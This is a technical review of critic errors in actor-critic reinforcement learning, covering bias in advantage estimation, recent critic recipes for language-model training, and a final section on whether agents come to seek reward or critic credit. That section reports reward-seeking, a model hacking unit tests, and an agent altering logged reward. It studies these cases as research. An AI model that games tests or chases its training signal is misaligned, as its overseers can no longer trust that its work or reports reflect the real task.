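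The experiments compared critics on eight navigation tasks that require the agent to gather or remember information, with 20 runs for each combination of method and settings. The actor-critic method used one-step residuals, which correspond to lambda = 0. The state-only critic was competitive in one task, failed completely in four, and slowly settled on inferior behaviour in two. In the remaining task, its performance collapsed after a promising start. The critic with both inputs matched or beat the alternatives in all eight tasks.

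In the Heaven-Hell task, the agent stands at a fork where one branch leads to a reward and the other to a penalty. It can learn which is which by first visiting a priest. Only the critic that received both the state and the history led to a policy that solved the task. At the fork, that critic gave higher values if the agent had visited the priest, while the state-only critic gave the same values either way. This is the clearest documented case of a critic error suppressing a useful behaviour. The error may not be the only cause of the state-only critic's failure, since the shifting target can also destabilize training. A critic that received only the history failed too, so the task is difficult even without this error.

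A critic that receives only the agent's memory can confuse situations with different prospects, because the memory usually compresses the agent's history. Lambrechts and colleagues, who call this aliasing, derived upper bounds on the error of an actor-critic method with linear networks after a finite amount of training. When the critic received only the memory, the bounds had extra terms that depended on how far the hidden-state probabilities implied by the memory differed from those implied by the full history. These terms disappeared when the critic also received the hidden state. Upper bounds don't prove that either method learns faster, and the result may not carry over to deep networks. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) extends the unbiasedness result to critics that receive any signal that depends on the hidden state, so designers don't need access to the full state.

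### How much the bias matters at lambda = 0.95

In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026) tested several critics with PPO and the usual lambda of 0.95. A simulated drone with a low-resolution camera had ten seconds to come within 20 centimetres of another drone. One arena was open, and in the other a wall with a gap could hide the target. The state-only critic matched the best critic in the open arena and fell only slightly behind in the arena with the wall, over 20 runs of each.

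This is a much smaller penalty than in the navigation tasks. The higher lambda is one plausible reason. Another is that the drone received reward directly for keeping its target near the centre of the camera's view. That term could add up to 5 points over a full episode, compared with 10 for a capture, so the drone had a reason to look for its target even if the critic gave no credit for looking. We can therefore conclude little from these results about tasks in which gathering information earns no direct reward.

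The best critic in these tests received the hidden state and the policy's own memory, and it learned faster than one that trained a second network to summarize the history. Louette and colleagues prove that the critic needs no other inputs. The policy's next action depends on the history only through its memory, and the environment's response depends only on the hidden state and the action. The two inputs together therefore determine the probabilities of everything that follows, even if the memory has lost much of the history.

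Louette and colleagues found that a critic given the hidden state, the current observation and the previous action failed to learn in either arena. They take this as confirmation that the critic needs a memory, but the state-only critic also had no memory and did well, so the result is hard to explain.

### Language-model critics that receive the answer

Critics for language models can also receive hidden information, such as a reference answer. Venkatraman and colleagues gave the critic this information along with the full text that the policy had written, so their critic does not have the defect of a state-only one. They state that the update remains unbiased at lambda = 1 if the extra information is independent of the next token, given the text so far. A fixed reference answer meets this condition, as do other responses to the same prompt and their rewards, but the response's own later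 tokens and final reward do not.

In training runs with 4-billion-parameter models, the better-informed critic led to the highest rewards in all four setups. The gain was largest in Sudoku, where the policy filled one cell per turn and the critic received the solved grid. Without the solution, a critic has to work out much of the puzzle to judge whether a partly filled grid is still correct. Lambda was 1 in these runs, so the extra information could help only by reducing noise.

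A further comparison on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, with two runs per setting, used a lower lambda of about 0.99989. At that value the final reward keeps about 40% of its weight in the credit for a token 8,192 steps earlier. Rewards improved with both the ordinary and the better-informed critic, so any bias the critics added did less harm than the noise they removed would have done.

These tasks do not test whether the agent learns to neglect gathering information, because the policy can in principle work out the answer from the prompt. The risk would be greater for an agent that must search files or run tests before it acts. A critic that receives both the reference solution and the agent's text could learn to compare the two and largely ignore what the agent has learned. It would then behave like a state-only critic and undervalue a search that gives the agent useful information but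 does not change the draft solution. Whether real critics do this is an open question.

The table also covers how critic errors affect episode length and the preference for early rewards that comes from gamma. Every row except the last assumes complete episodes and a lambda below 1.

| Type of critic error | Behaviour that training reinforces | Does more on-policy data remove the error? |
|---|---|---|
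| Overrates a bad state that it can distinguish from others | Seeking that state | Usually, because the extra visits lower the prediction |
| Gives a bad state the value of a good one that looks similar | Producing the appearance of the good state | Only in part: the habit stops growing but persists |
| Underrates a state from which the policy can recover | Avoiding methods that pass through that state | Often not, because the visits that would correct it become rare |
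| Ignores what the agent has learned, because the critic receives only the hidden state | Acting without gathering information | No, and a policy that rarely gathers information may stop altogether |
| Overrates all unfinished states | Prolonging the episode | Usually, but slowly if the critic's targets bootstrap |
| Underrates all unfinished states | Ending the episode early | Near the start of episodes, but less so for later states that the agent no longer reaches |
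| None, but gamma is below 1 | Preferring smaller rewards that come sooner | No, because the critic has no error to correct |

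## How can the bias be reduced, and what does each remedy give up?

The bias B is a weighted sum of the critic's errors in later states. Every remedy reduces it by shrinking the errors, shrinking their weights, or no longer using predictions in place of reward. Each also requires more compute, adds noise or makes credit coarser. None of them removes the bias from discounting, which language-model training mostly avoids by setting gamma to 1.

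### Fixing the standard recipe

Qi and colleagues argue that critics fail in language-model training because of how programs train and use them. To find the faults, they changed a standard PPO program one component at a time. Each run trained for 1,500 iterations of 1,024 responses on the 1,460 solvable problems described earlier, and they measured accuracy on AIME 2025 to check whether the model was also improving on new problems.

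Even at lambda = 1, ordinary PPO's reward rose and then collapsed. The critic is only a baseline at that setting, so bootstrapping did not cause the collapse. A different clipping rule, DPPO (divergence proximal policy optimization), fixed the problem. PPO limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, while DPPO limits the change in the probability itself. With a PPO clipping width of 0.2, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.012 for a token of probability 0.01, and beyond 0.96 for a token of probability 0.8. Under DPPO with a threshold of 0.1, the limits would be 0.11 and 0.9.

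DPPO was stable at lambda = 1 but became unstable again at lambda = 0.99. The two runs differed only in how much they bootstrapped, so this is direct evidence that a critic's errors can destabilize training. Qi and colleagues kept lambda at 0.99 as a stress test and looked for changes that would make training stable.

| Change | What it does to the critic's errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Confine predictions to the reward's range | Caps the size of any error | Training became stable and the reward approached 1 |
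| Train the critic on the final reward | Stops the critic from learning its own mistakes | Steadier and faster training |
| Leave the advantages unscaled | Stops errors from being magnified late in training | Similar reward, with a smaller loss of AIME accuracy |
| Adapt lambda to response length | Lowers the weight of errors in long responses | Faster than lambda = 1, with less overfitting than 0.99 |

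The bound on predictions also bounds B. If rewards and predictions both lie between 0 and 1, no error exceeds 1, so B does not exceed 1 when gamma = 1.

The third change concerns the rescaling of each batch of advantages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which is common in PPO implementations. True advantages shrink as the policy approaches perfect performance, and the updates should shrink with them. Suppose lambda is 1 and the critic predicts the average success rate. The advantages have a standard deviation of 0.5 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 0.1 when it succeeds 99% of the time, so rescaling multiplies them by 2 in the first case and by about 10 in the second. At a lower lambda, rescaling also magnifies the critic's errors, which may not shrink as the policy improves.

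With a fixed lambda of 0.99, the model fitted the training problems fastest, but its AIME accuracy fell after an early peak. The length-adaptive rule with alpha = 0.4 was the best compromise. It gives the final reward a weight of about e^(−2.5), or 0.08, in the first token's credit, so a critic error that lasts for the whole response still enters that credit at 92% of its size. The recipe therefore works mainly by making the critic more accurate.

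Qi and colleagues call the combination Best Practice Critic Optimization (BPCO). They compared it with two methods that used the same number of responses and the same DPPO objective. One was Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, and it used 16 responses per problem. The other used a critic with Monte Carlo targets and the length-adaptive rule, but kept the unbounded output and the rescaling.

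On about 40,300 problems, with responses of up to 24,000 tokens, BPCO achieved higher training reward and AIME accuracy than both alternatives. Restoring the rescaling reduced performance only slightly in this setting, perhaps because training had not converged. BPCO also outperformed the older critic recipe on two 30-billion-parameter models, and on one of them the older recipe's AIME accuracy did not improve after the first 100 steps. Compared with Dr. GRPO, BPCO did better on one model and equally well on the other. When a language model graded open-ended answers against a rubric, BPCO learned faster than Dr. GRPO, which eventually caught up.

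These comparisons match the number of responses but leave out the critic's compute and memory. BPCO also requires a known reward range, and the evidence covers only mathematics and rubric grading.

### A critic that reasons before it scores

*Bringing Value Models Back* changes the critic with a method called Generative Actor-Critic (GenAC), which splits a response into segments of about 120 tokens. At each boundary, the critic writes about 300 tokens of analysis and then gives the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. Including the policy's size and recent average reward in the prompt lowers the critic's mean squared error from 0.058 to 0.051.

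The critic first learns the format from examples written by GPT-5. It then trains by reinforcement learning on partial solutions from a frozen policy, with the reward

1 − (r − v)^2

where r is the outcome, 0 or 1, and v is the critic's estimate. If the true chance of success is V, this reward averages 1 − V(1 − V) − (v − V)^2, so the critic does best by reporting V.

| Test | Standard critic | Reasoning critic |
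|---|---|---|
| Squared error, problems like those in training | 0.067 | 0.053 |
| Squared error, easier mathematics | 0.131 | 0.080 |
| Squared error, competition mathematics | 0.052 | 0.025 |
| Squared error, science questions | 0.058 | 0.030 |
| Picks the best of 2 continuations | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| Picks the best of 8 continuations | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The reasoning critic is better on every test, though it still fails to identify the best of eight continuations two-thirds of the time. Its advantage is smallest on problems like those in training, where its typical error is 0.23 against 0.26.

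The effect on the policy was modest. After 200 training steps, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GenAC averaged 51.9% over six mathematics tests in its only run. Three runs with a pretrained standard critic averaged 50.9%, with a best of 51.2%, and three GRPO runs averaged 50.0%. GenAC's lead over the standard critic came almost entirely from two of the six tests.

All of these runs used lambda = 1, so neither critic's errors could bias the expected update, and the gain therefore came from a less noisy baseline. A reasoning critic might help more at a lower lambda, where its smaller errors would also reduce bias, but these experiments did not test that.

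GenAC requires about 2.1 times the compute of PPO per iteration and 3.8 times that of GRPO. VinePPO, which replaces the critic with extra rollouts, requires 4.3 times as much as PPO by the same estimate. Scoring longer segments, or training the critic on only some of its outputs, would bring GenAC's compute closer to PPO's. This reduction is only calculated, and the effect of these changes on accuracy is unknown.

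### Giving the critic information that the policy lacks

Another way to improve a critic, which takes less compute, is to show it the reference answer, as Venkatraman and colleagues at Mistral AI advocate. At lambda = 1, this adds no bias because the answer does not depend on the next token.

The response's own final reward depends on the next token. A critic given this reward as an input could predict it perfectly, so every advantage would be zero.

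At a lower lambda, errors in the critic's predictions for later states enter B, so independence from the next token is not enough to remove the bias. The reference answer can still help by making these errors smaller, but the bias disappears only if the critic is exact.

When no reference answer exists, the critic can use the other responses to the same prompt instead. In a task where the model predicts a program's output from its input, or its input from its output, an ordinary critic did slightly worse than a group average. A critic that also received the other three responses and their rewards did better than both.

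The benefit varies by task and was largest for Sudoku. Qi and colleagues found that the reference answer sped up training on 1,460 problems, but AIME accuracy peaked sooner and then fell. With 40,300 problems, it also improved AIME accuracy. With rubric grading, giving the critic the rubric helped it explain more of the variance in rewards but did not improve the policy.

Venkatraman and colleagues also combine the critic with a group average. Their baseline, TETHER, is

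(1 − rho) × (mean reward of the other responses) + rho × V-hat(s_t)

The program starts with rho at 0 and adjusts it after each batch to whatever value best predicts the rewards, so a poor critic has little influence. It computes a batch's advantages before using that batch to adjust rho, which keeps the baseline independent of the response being scored. TETHER beat the critic alone on all four tasks. Compared with the group average, it did better on reasoning puzzles and formal proofs, tied on the program task, and did worse on Sudoku.

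Each run with a critic used two more eight-GPU machines than the corresponding run without one, which raised the total from two machines to four on the puzzles and from four to six on Sudoku.

### Relying on the critic less

Setting lambda to 1 removes all of the critic's bias if episodes run to their end, but it adds noise. Venkatraman and colleagues recommend this setting as the default, although their side test at a lambda of about 0.99989 gave higher rewards.

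Recent recipes bootstrap far less than *VAPO* did in 2025, when the final reward had a weight of about two in a billion in the first token's credit. That weight was 0.08 with the alpha of 0.4 that worked best for Qi and colleagues, and it was 0.40 in a side test by Venkatraman and colleagues. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, set alpha to 1.5, which raises the weight to 0.51. A critic error that lasts for the whole response still has a weight of 0.49 in the first token's credit.

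### Bootstrapping only between segments

Another way to rely on the critic less is to use its predictions only at certain points. Segmental Advantage Estimation, which *Bringing Value Models Back* cites, applies PPO to segments of text, and Turn-PPO treats each turn of an agent as one action. GAE then multiplies by lambda once per segment or turn instead of once per token.

With lambda = 0.95 and 1,000 tokens remaining, token-level GAE gives the final reward a weight of about 10^−23. With segments of 100 tokens, the weight is 0.95^10, or 0.60. Token-level GAE would give the same weight at lambda = 0.9995, so raising lambda can achieve most of the reduction in bias without segments. Segments also let the designer choose where to trust the critic, for example at the end of a reasoning step rather than in the middle of a formula.

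Giving every token in a segment the segment's advantage makes credit less precise. In any one response, a mistake gets the same credit as the sound tokens in its segment. With an exact critic, this adds noise but no bias, because the tokens after a given token contribute zero on average and the tokens before it contribute an amount that does not depend on it.

Hou and colleagues tested a turn-level version on a 30-billion-parameter model that solved mathematics problems with Python. After 400 steps, token-level values gave 89.8% on AIME 2025, while the two turn-level variants gave 85.8% and 87.3%. On BeyondAIME, a harder set, token-level values gave 66.8%, and the turn-level variants gave 60.5% and 62.8%. They conclude that critics and policies need the token-level signal.

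The definition of a turn's value could also explain the result. One variant used the critic's prediction at the turn's last token, and the other used the average prediction over all its tokens. Both depend on what the policy wrote during the turn, so neither is a valid baseline for that turn. Suppose a tool call raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8, and nothing changes afterwards. An exact critic predicts about 0.8 at the end of that turn and 0.8 at the end of the next, so the tool call gets almost no credit at any lambda. A fairer test would subtract the prediction made before the turn began.

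### Critics for single long runs

Agents that write code or use tools produce runs of very different lengths. Asynchronous training saves time by updating the policy while other runs are still in progress. This works poorly with methods that compare a group of runs from the same prompt, because they must wait for the slowest run in each group, and by then the others may come from an outdated policy. Hou and colleagues at Tsinghua University instead use one run per prompt, so they have no group to compare with and need a good critic.

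Hou and colleagues' method, SAO, updates the critic twice for each policy update. If one critic update closes 10% of the gap between the predictions and the true values, two close 19%. In the earlier example of a steadily improving policy, this would cut the predictions' lag from 0.02 to about 0.011. They also freeze the critic's attention layers, whose gradients had been unstable, and pretrain the critic on much more data than before.

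GAE in SAO also skips the text that tools return. Otherwise, at lambda = 0.999, a 2,000-token tool output would multiply the weight of everything after it by 0.135, even though the policy wrote none of it. Hou and colleagues say that skipping this text filters out the randomness of the environment, but it does so only in part, because the next prediction still depends on the tool's output.

| Training method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
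|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3% | 74.8% |
| One critic update per policy update | 95.0% | 69.8% |
| Critic's attention layers not frozen | 90.6% | 74.5% |
| GRPO with the same safeguard against outdated data | 93.5% | 70.8% |
| No critic, baseline from each prompt's last eight rewards | 79.8% | 55.3% |

On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the model trained with SAO solved 29.8%, compared with 27.0% for GRPO and 23.0% before training. The last row of the table suggests that a critic helps a lot when each prompt gets one run. But the baseline in that row used each prompt's last eight rewards, which came from older versions of the policy, so it was a weak comparison. Z.AI used SAO to train GLM-5.2, its open 750-billion-parameter model.

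Bai and colleagues at JD.com point out that few others can repeat SAO's critic pretraining because its value model is not public. Without that pretraining, their critic began with errors far larger than those of a constant prediction, and the policy fell behind GRPO early in training. Their remedy, *Li²SAO*, starts with eight responses per prompt and trains the policy on group comparisons, as GRPO does. Meanwhile, the critic learns to predict each response's reward minus its group's average. This target removes the effect of prompt difficulty, so the critic can lower its loss only by learning which responses do better than others.

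The program switches to single runs and GAE once the critic has, for ten steps in a row, explained more than 20% of the variance in the centred rewards and ranked successful responses above failed ones more than 65% of the time. The switch comes after step 60 at the earliest, and a limit of 150 steps applies if the critic never meets both conditions.

| Average accuracy on AIME 2024 to 2026 | GRPO | SAO without pretraining | Li²SAO |
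|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, step 100 | 35.1% | 25.2% | 42.5% |
| Mathematics, step 500 | 63.6% | 61.9% | 67.0% |
| Mathematics with Python, step 100 | 51.4% | 45.4% | 52.2% |
| Mathematics with Python, step 500 | 61.8% | 63.2% | 64.6% |

The switch may introduce a temporary bias. Bai and colleagues note that the centred target does not identify a prompt's success rate. By their formula, if the policy solves a prompt 60% of the time, the ideal critic for this target predicts 0 at the start of the response and 0.27 for a partial solution with a 90% chance of success, both about 0.6 below the true value. GAE needs the true value, so just after the switch the critic would undervalue all unfinished text. With lambda below 1, this would add credit for ending responses early. The effect should fade as the critic learns the uncentred rewards, and the scores at step 500 suggest that it did no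 lasting harm.

Li²SAO gives up some of the speed of asynchronous training because it must wait for groups until the switch. These results come from one family of 4-billion-parameter models.

### Estimating advantages without bootstrapped values

Direct Advantage Estimation (Pan et al., 2022) trains a network to output the advantage of each action directly, instead of deriving it from a value function. The network's design makes the advantages in every state average to zero under the policy. Training minimizes the variance of the return after subtracting the advantages of the actions taken. In three families of tasks with discrete actions, the method beat GAE in most environments.

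The zero-average constraint requires an output for every available action, which takes little computation for a game with a few moves but much more for a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. The method can also still be biased, because any error in a learned advantage enters the update directly.

### Training without a critic

GRPO has no critic errors, but it needs several responses per prompt and gives every token in a response the same credit. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *FlashREINFORCE* that a critic is unnecessary even with one run per prompt. Their method subtracts the batch's average reward from each run's reward, discards runs from policies that have drifted too far from the current one, and averages the loss within each run before averaging across runs.

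A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way for 6,000 updates, on data about four updates old, raised its average on AIME 2024 and 2025 from 21.7% to 33.7%. With the same number of runs per update and the same loss, FlashREINFORCE stayed within half a point of a group baseline. A 30-billion-parameter model that could call Python averaged 67.1% over three tests with FlashREINFORCE, against 60.3% with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model stopped calling Python within about 200 steps under GRPO but kept calling it under FlashREINFORCE.

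The batch average does not adjust for a prompt's difficulty, so the credit is noisier. In the earlier example of a policy that nearly always solves half its prompts and nearly always fails the rest, the credit has a variance of 0.25, compared with 0.0475 for a baseline equal to each prompt's success rate. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that the method penalizes every token in a failed run, including those in useful steps.

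Dropping the critic does not remove every bias. Dividing each run's loss by its length T changes what the policy learns to maximize. With data from the current policy, the expected update is the gradient of the average of

(R − b) / T

where R is the reward and b is the batch average, held fixed. Suppose b is 0.5. An answer after 500 tokens that is right 60% of the time scores 0.1/500 = 0.0002, and an answer after 4,000 tokens that is right 90% of the time scores 0.4/4,000 = 0.0001. The update therefore favours the shorter, less accurate answer. On a prompt where success is rarer than the batch average, the same formula favours longer responses. This bias is not specific to critic-free training, because the objective that Bai and colleagues state also divides by length.

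Averaging over all tokens in the batch would avoid this bias, but it made training unstable. Within 150 updates of the switch, 45.3% of responses hit the length limit. Hu and colleagues explain that failed runs tend to be longer, so they outweigh the successful ones when every token counts equally.

Their baselines were all critic-free, so the experiments do not show how FlashREINFORCE compares with a well-trained critic such as SAO's.

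## Does an agent trained on a wrong critic come to pursue what the critic overvalues?

Suppose a policy learns to write premature summaries because its critic overrates them. Saying that this agent "pursues what the critic overvalues" could mean three things. The reinforcement claim is that training makes behaviour that leads to overrated states more common. The general-aim claim is that the policy learns an aim matching the critic's errors and acts on it in settings unlike those in training. The signal-seeking claim is that the policy represents the training signal itself and chooses actions because they would raise it.

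The hidden reward in B supports only the reinforcement claim. It changes the probabilities of actions in the states the policy visits during training, but that alone does not determine how the policy will act in other states.

### What the broader claims need

The policy can learn a general aim only if the critic overrates a recognizable kind of state in many different situations and the error lasts through enough refits for the policy to learn from it. The policy must also respond to what those situations have in common instead of learning a separate habit for each.

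How much a habit spreads depends on whether the policy uses the same parameters in different situations. Suppose the policy can write a premature summary in both algebra and geometry problems, and the critic overrates these summaries only in algebra. In the earlier example at lambda = 0, a premature summary got 0.23 more credit than carrying on. In geometry, where the critic is right, it gets 0.4 less. If the network distinguishes the two subjects, it learns a different habit in each. If the same parameters set the probability in both, the two updates add up, and premature summaries become more common in both subjects as long as more than about 63% of the problems are algebra. Even then, the policy has only learned a habit. If it were pursuing the kind of state the critic overrates, it would also find new ways to reach it.

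Signal-seeking also requires the policy to represent the process that assigns its credit and to use that representation to predict which actions will receive more credit. Training will favour acting on those predictions only if doing so receives more credit than the policy's usual behaviour.

### What reaches the policy from the critic

Under GAE, the critic influences the policy through one number per action, the advantage estimate A_t. The policy does not receive V-hat as an input, and training does not differentiate through the critic to find better actions. A critic error can therefore affect the policy only after the policy samples an action that leads to the misjudged state.

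Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) and its successor TD3, two methods for continuous actions such as motor torques, do optimize through the critic. Their critic, Q-hat(s, a), takes the action as an input, and the program changes the policy along

gradient of Q-hat(s, a) with respect to a × gradient of the policy's action with respect to its parameters

DDPG moves its policy towards whichever nearby action the critic rates more highly, even if the agent has never tried it. If Q-hat has a false peak nearby, the policy moves towards it. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger showed in 2018 that DDPG's critic overestimates values in practice. Their algorithm, TD3, reduces this overestimation by training two critics and using the lower of the two predictions in the targets.

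A learned evaluator has even more influence if the agent uses it to plan while acting, because its errors then still affect the agent's actions after training. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that if the reward model used in planning is systematically biased, improving the agent's model of its environment can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

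Once training ends, an agent trained with GAE normally runs without its critic. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) notes that an agent with a training cutoff only chooses actions after the cutoff and no longer learns from feedback. If the agent still pursues what the critic overrated, that tendency must be in the policy's parameters.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

The best-known argument against signal-seeking is Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner, an AI safety researcher, calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He argues that reinforcement learning will not, in general, produce agents that mainly value reward. In 2023 he added a note that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, the family that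 uses GAE.

In Turner's account, a reward update makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network is processing trash and cans at those moments, so training strengthens the computations that get trash into cans. The robot may later learn that the button changes its network, but training has never strengthened decisions aimed at getting the button pressed.

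One objection is that training selects for agents that get high reward. Turner replies that it selects equally strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only at the goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as much for reaching red objects. He adds that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing animals that aim at fitness.

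The same argument applies when the training signal is part reward and part critic error, because the update uses only their sum. A credit of +0.3 has the same effect whether it comes from a real reward or an overrated state. An agent is even less likely to learn to seek the critic's error than to seek reward, because a reward often corresponds to something the agent can observe, such as a passing test, while the error appears in no observation and changes each time the critic is refit.

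But the same reasoning makes a general aim more plausible. If the critic overrates text that looks finished, training strengthens the computations that make text look finished, and those computations may also operate on new kinds of problems. This can happen even if the policy does not represent the critic.

### Replies to Turner

Some people dispute how widely the argument applies. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024) attributes to the writer Gwern the view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. This view is most convincing for agents that plan by searching for actions with high predicted reward. It does not settle whether reward is the target for a policy trained with GAE and run without a planner.

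Another reply is that Turner's robot starts with no concept of reward, whereas a pretrained language model has read about rewards, graders and reinforcement learning. The model may already produce some reasoning about its grader before reinforcement learning begins, and training can then strengthen that reasoning. Turner acknowledges that he had not analysed how pretraining affects his argument.

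*Physics of RL* (2026) explores this possibility with a toy model. Each response either includes reasoning about the grader, which the model treats as reward-seeking, or doesn't, and each kind has its own success rate, which improves with practice. Reward-seeking can take over if it starts with a higher success rate or improves faster. If the habit of reward-seeking and the skill at it also transfer between tasks, training on more varied tasks can make it dominate even when it was rare at first. The model is heavily simplified, and its author has not tested it on a trained system, though the post reports that such reasoning has emerged naturally in real training.

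In that model, reasoning about the grader spreads because it helps. The prompt often reveals how the grader works, for example by listing the tests that code must pass. It doesn't reveal the critic's errors, so reasoning about the critic would rarely help. A language-model policy might still have indirect information about those errors, because developers often start the critic from the policy's checkpoint. Liu and colleagues found that two critics from the same checkpoint made the same mistakes. If a policy shares its critic's weaknesses, it may be drawn to the states the critic overrates without reasoning about the critic. No one seems to have tested this conjecture.

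A model that games its tests is not necessarily seeking reward. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay favourably, later clarified that he considers reward-seeking behaviour very likely, and cited Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hacking of unit tests as an example. But a model that had only learned to make tests pass would do the same thing. Only a situation where passing the tests and raising the reward require different actions would distinguish the two motives.

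### An agent that wants credit for each action

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes a version of signal-seeking that fits GAE more closely. It distinguishes agents that want high reward over the whole episode from agents that want whatever reinforces the current action, defined as the return from that action onwards. The two behave alike when the only reward comes at the end of the episode. The post adds that PPO's advantage clipping could give different actions in the same episode slightly different incentives.

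A wrong critic creates a larger difference between wanting reward and wanting credit. Entering an overrated state would not help an agent that wanted reward over the whole episode, because the real reward does not change, but it would help an agent that wanted credit for its current action whenever lambda is below 1. Part of the later correction then falls only on other actions.

Redwood Research considers this motive somewhat less plausible when an action is a single token, because that leaves little room for computation. But the policy would only have to behave as if it wanted the credit, without reasoning about it at every step.

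The policy would also have to target the quantity used in training. In an earlier post, Redwood Research considers an agent that tries to increase the reward number stored in the log files. If it changes the logs but not the reward used in training, its behaviour isn't reinforced. Similarly, an agent gets no reinforcement for altering a recorded copy of the critic's prediction after the program has computed the advantages.

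### What a critic in a video game responded to

The most detailed evidence comes from CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin at the end of the level. In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun with PPO for about two billion steps, with gamma = 0.999 and lambda = 0.95. The coin gives the only reward, so the critic in effect predicts the discounted chance of finishing the level.

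They used attribution, which estimates how much each part of a network's input or internal activity contributes to its output. Coins generally raised the critic's prediction, and enemies and buzzsaws lowered it. To find the critic's errors, they searched for steps with unusually high or low GAE estimates. In one case, the prediction rose from 95% to 98% for one step because the network mistook a curved background shape for a coin. In another, it fell from 94% to 85% for one step because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

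Hilton and colleagues judged both errors too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. The formula for B suggests such errors would also matter little during training. If the whole jump were an error, it would add only 0.0015 to the credit of the action that led to it, and if the whole drop were an error, it would subtract 0.0045.

Their agent used one network for both the policy and the critic. All the layers were shared except the last, which had one output for the value and nine for the actions. Fitting the critic therefore also changes the features the policy uses, which lets the critic affect the policy other than through the advantages.

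An editing experiment shows that the policy relied on a feature that also mattered to the critic. The researchers identified internal features by their contribution to the critic's prediction, then changed the network's weights to remove the one that detected buzzsaws. The share of levels the agent lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while its other failures hardly changed. The result does not show that the policy valued what the critic valued, since any competent agent has to detect buzzsaws to avoid them.

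### When the policy and the critic want different things

Every CoinRun level ends with both a coin and a wall, so a critic can predict success from either. Ordinary training cannot resolve this ambiguity. Hilton and colleagues noted that the critic could divide credit between the two in many ways with similar results.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to the wall, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers also found that the agent Hilton's team had published ignored a relocated coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failure.

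They then examined the critic on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a coin. It predicted much higher values at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. The critic had therefore learned to value the end of the level, and the policy seemed to pursue it.

To check whether the policy and the critic had learned the same thing, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The critic's prediction was highest when the agent was touching the wall and had not yet passed it. A policy seeking what the critic valued should have stopped there or turned back, but the agent kept moving right and went through the wall in all 114 cases. The researchers concluded that the policy had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value the wall, and called the policy's aim a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy".

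This result is the most direct evidence that a policy need not pursue what its critic values, even when both come from the same training run. It is weaker evidence about critic errors during training. In the training levels, the wall reliably marked the coin's position, so the critic was right to value it. The critic became wrong only in the modified levels, after learning had stopped. Reward alone could have taught the policy to run right, and the critic may have predicted lower values beyond the wall only because it had never encountered such states.

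*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that when training approximately maximizes average return, an agent can learn the wrong aim even without critic error. If only 1% of levels distinguish the intended goal from a substitute, an agent that pursues the substitute loses at most 1% of the achievable average reward, which approximate training may not correct. The paper also proves that training to minimize the largest expected regret (the shortfall from the best achievable return) rules out this failure. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than training on randomly varied levels, but they did not always find the policy the theory calls for.

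Looking inside the policy could show whether it represents values at all. *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents* describes attempts to read a state's value from the hidden activations of a PPO agent's policy and value networks. The researchers did not measure how closely the results matched the critic's output or the actual returns, so the paper does not show whether a policy's internal estimates inherit the critic's errors.

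### An experiment that would separate the claims

The three claims imply different results if researchers plant a known error in the critic. Suppose a language-model agent plays a text game where it can reach the exit through blue rooms or grey rooms. The blue route takes 50 steps and succeeds 10 percentage points less often than the grey route. When computing advantages, the training program adds 0.2 to the critic's prediction in every blue room. It trains the critic on actual returns without this bonus, so refitting the critic neither removes nor spreads the error.

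At lambda = 0.95 and gamma = 1, the planted error adds about 0.18 to the credit for choosing the blue route. That outweighs the route's real disadvantage of 0.1, so the policy should learn to prefer blue rooms. At lambda = 1, the error should have no effect on the average update, and the policy should learn to prefer grey rooms. The position of the blue rooms must vary during training, or the policy may learn a direction, as the CoinRun agents did, instead of a colour.

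The researchers would then remove the critic, stop training, and test the agent in new games.

| Test | Reinforcement only | General aim | Signal-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training games | Prefers blue rooms at lambda = 0.95 but not at lambda = 1 | Same | Same |
| New games where reaching a blue room requires a costly detour | Makes no special effort | Takes the detour | Takes it only if it expects credit for doing so |
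| New games with a credible notice that training now favours green rooms | Ignores the notice | Still seeks blue rooms | Switches to green rooms |

Another group of agents could train at lambda = 1 and receive an explicit reward of 0.18 for choosing the blue route. If they behaved the same way in the new games as the agents with the planted error, the source of the credit would not matter, as Turner's argument implies.

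Experiments also need to test whether a brief critic error early in training has lasting effects. It might, because critics tend to be least accurate at the start, and Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows in a simplified setting that the strategies a model tries first can determine which solution it ends up with. Researchers could remove the planted error halfway through training and check whether the agent's preference for blue rooms disappears.

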